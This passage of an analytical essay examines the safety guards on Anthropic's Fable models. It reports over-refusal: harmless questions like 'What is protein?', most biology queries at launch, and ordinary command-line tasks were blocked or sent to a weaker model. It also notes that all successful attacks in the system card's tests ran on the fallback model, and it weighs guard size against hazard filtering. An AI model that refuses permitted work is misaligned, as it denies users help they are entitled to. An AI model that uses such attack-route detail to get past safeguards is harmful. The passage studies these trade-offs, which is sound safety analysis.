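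Besides using compute, the guards on Fable have blocked harmless questions. Anthropic said that they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" switched its author to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Professional biology research and drug development still trigger the switch.

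According to paddo (2026), in the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity guards fired on harmless tasks. The two models have the same weights, so the guards account for the difference. A loss of five points is hard to compare directly with a saving of half a per cent in computation, but a developer choosing between a large guard and a small one would surely care more about the lost points. If the larger guard makes fewer such mistakes, as Sharma and colleagues found in chemistry, it could easily be worth the extra computation.

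Hazard filtering would fit poorly with this way of selling a model. Fable and Mythos can share weights only because the weights hold the expert knowledge that Mythos customers want. The system card says that Anthropic cleaned and filtered its training data by methods including deduplication and classification, but its account of that data mentions no dangerous subject. Whatever the company removed, it treats the model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The testers generally had web search, so the assessment does not separate what the model knows from what it can look up. Either way, Anthropic says the model needs real-time guards, and step 3 of the argument, that only crude hazardous output remains, does not hold for it.

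A filtered generator might still be useful as the weaker fallback model that takes over when a guard fires. Opus now fills this role because it is less capable at biology, but it is a general model with plenty of knowledge, and paddo reports that every successful attack in the system card's attack tests ran on the fallback model. A fallback that had never learned the dangerous subject would give an attacker less help, and users whose harmless questions set off the guard would still get reasonable answers about most things. The guard that makes the switch could then be small, because it would only have to recognise the subject, and its false alarms would inconvenience users less than refusals do. No developer seems to have announced such a design. It would need a separate pretraining run for the fallback, and a strong guard would still have to check what the fallback wrote about any document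 that came with the question.
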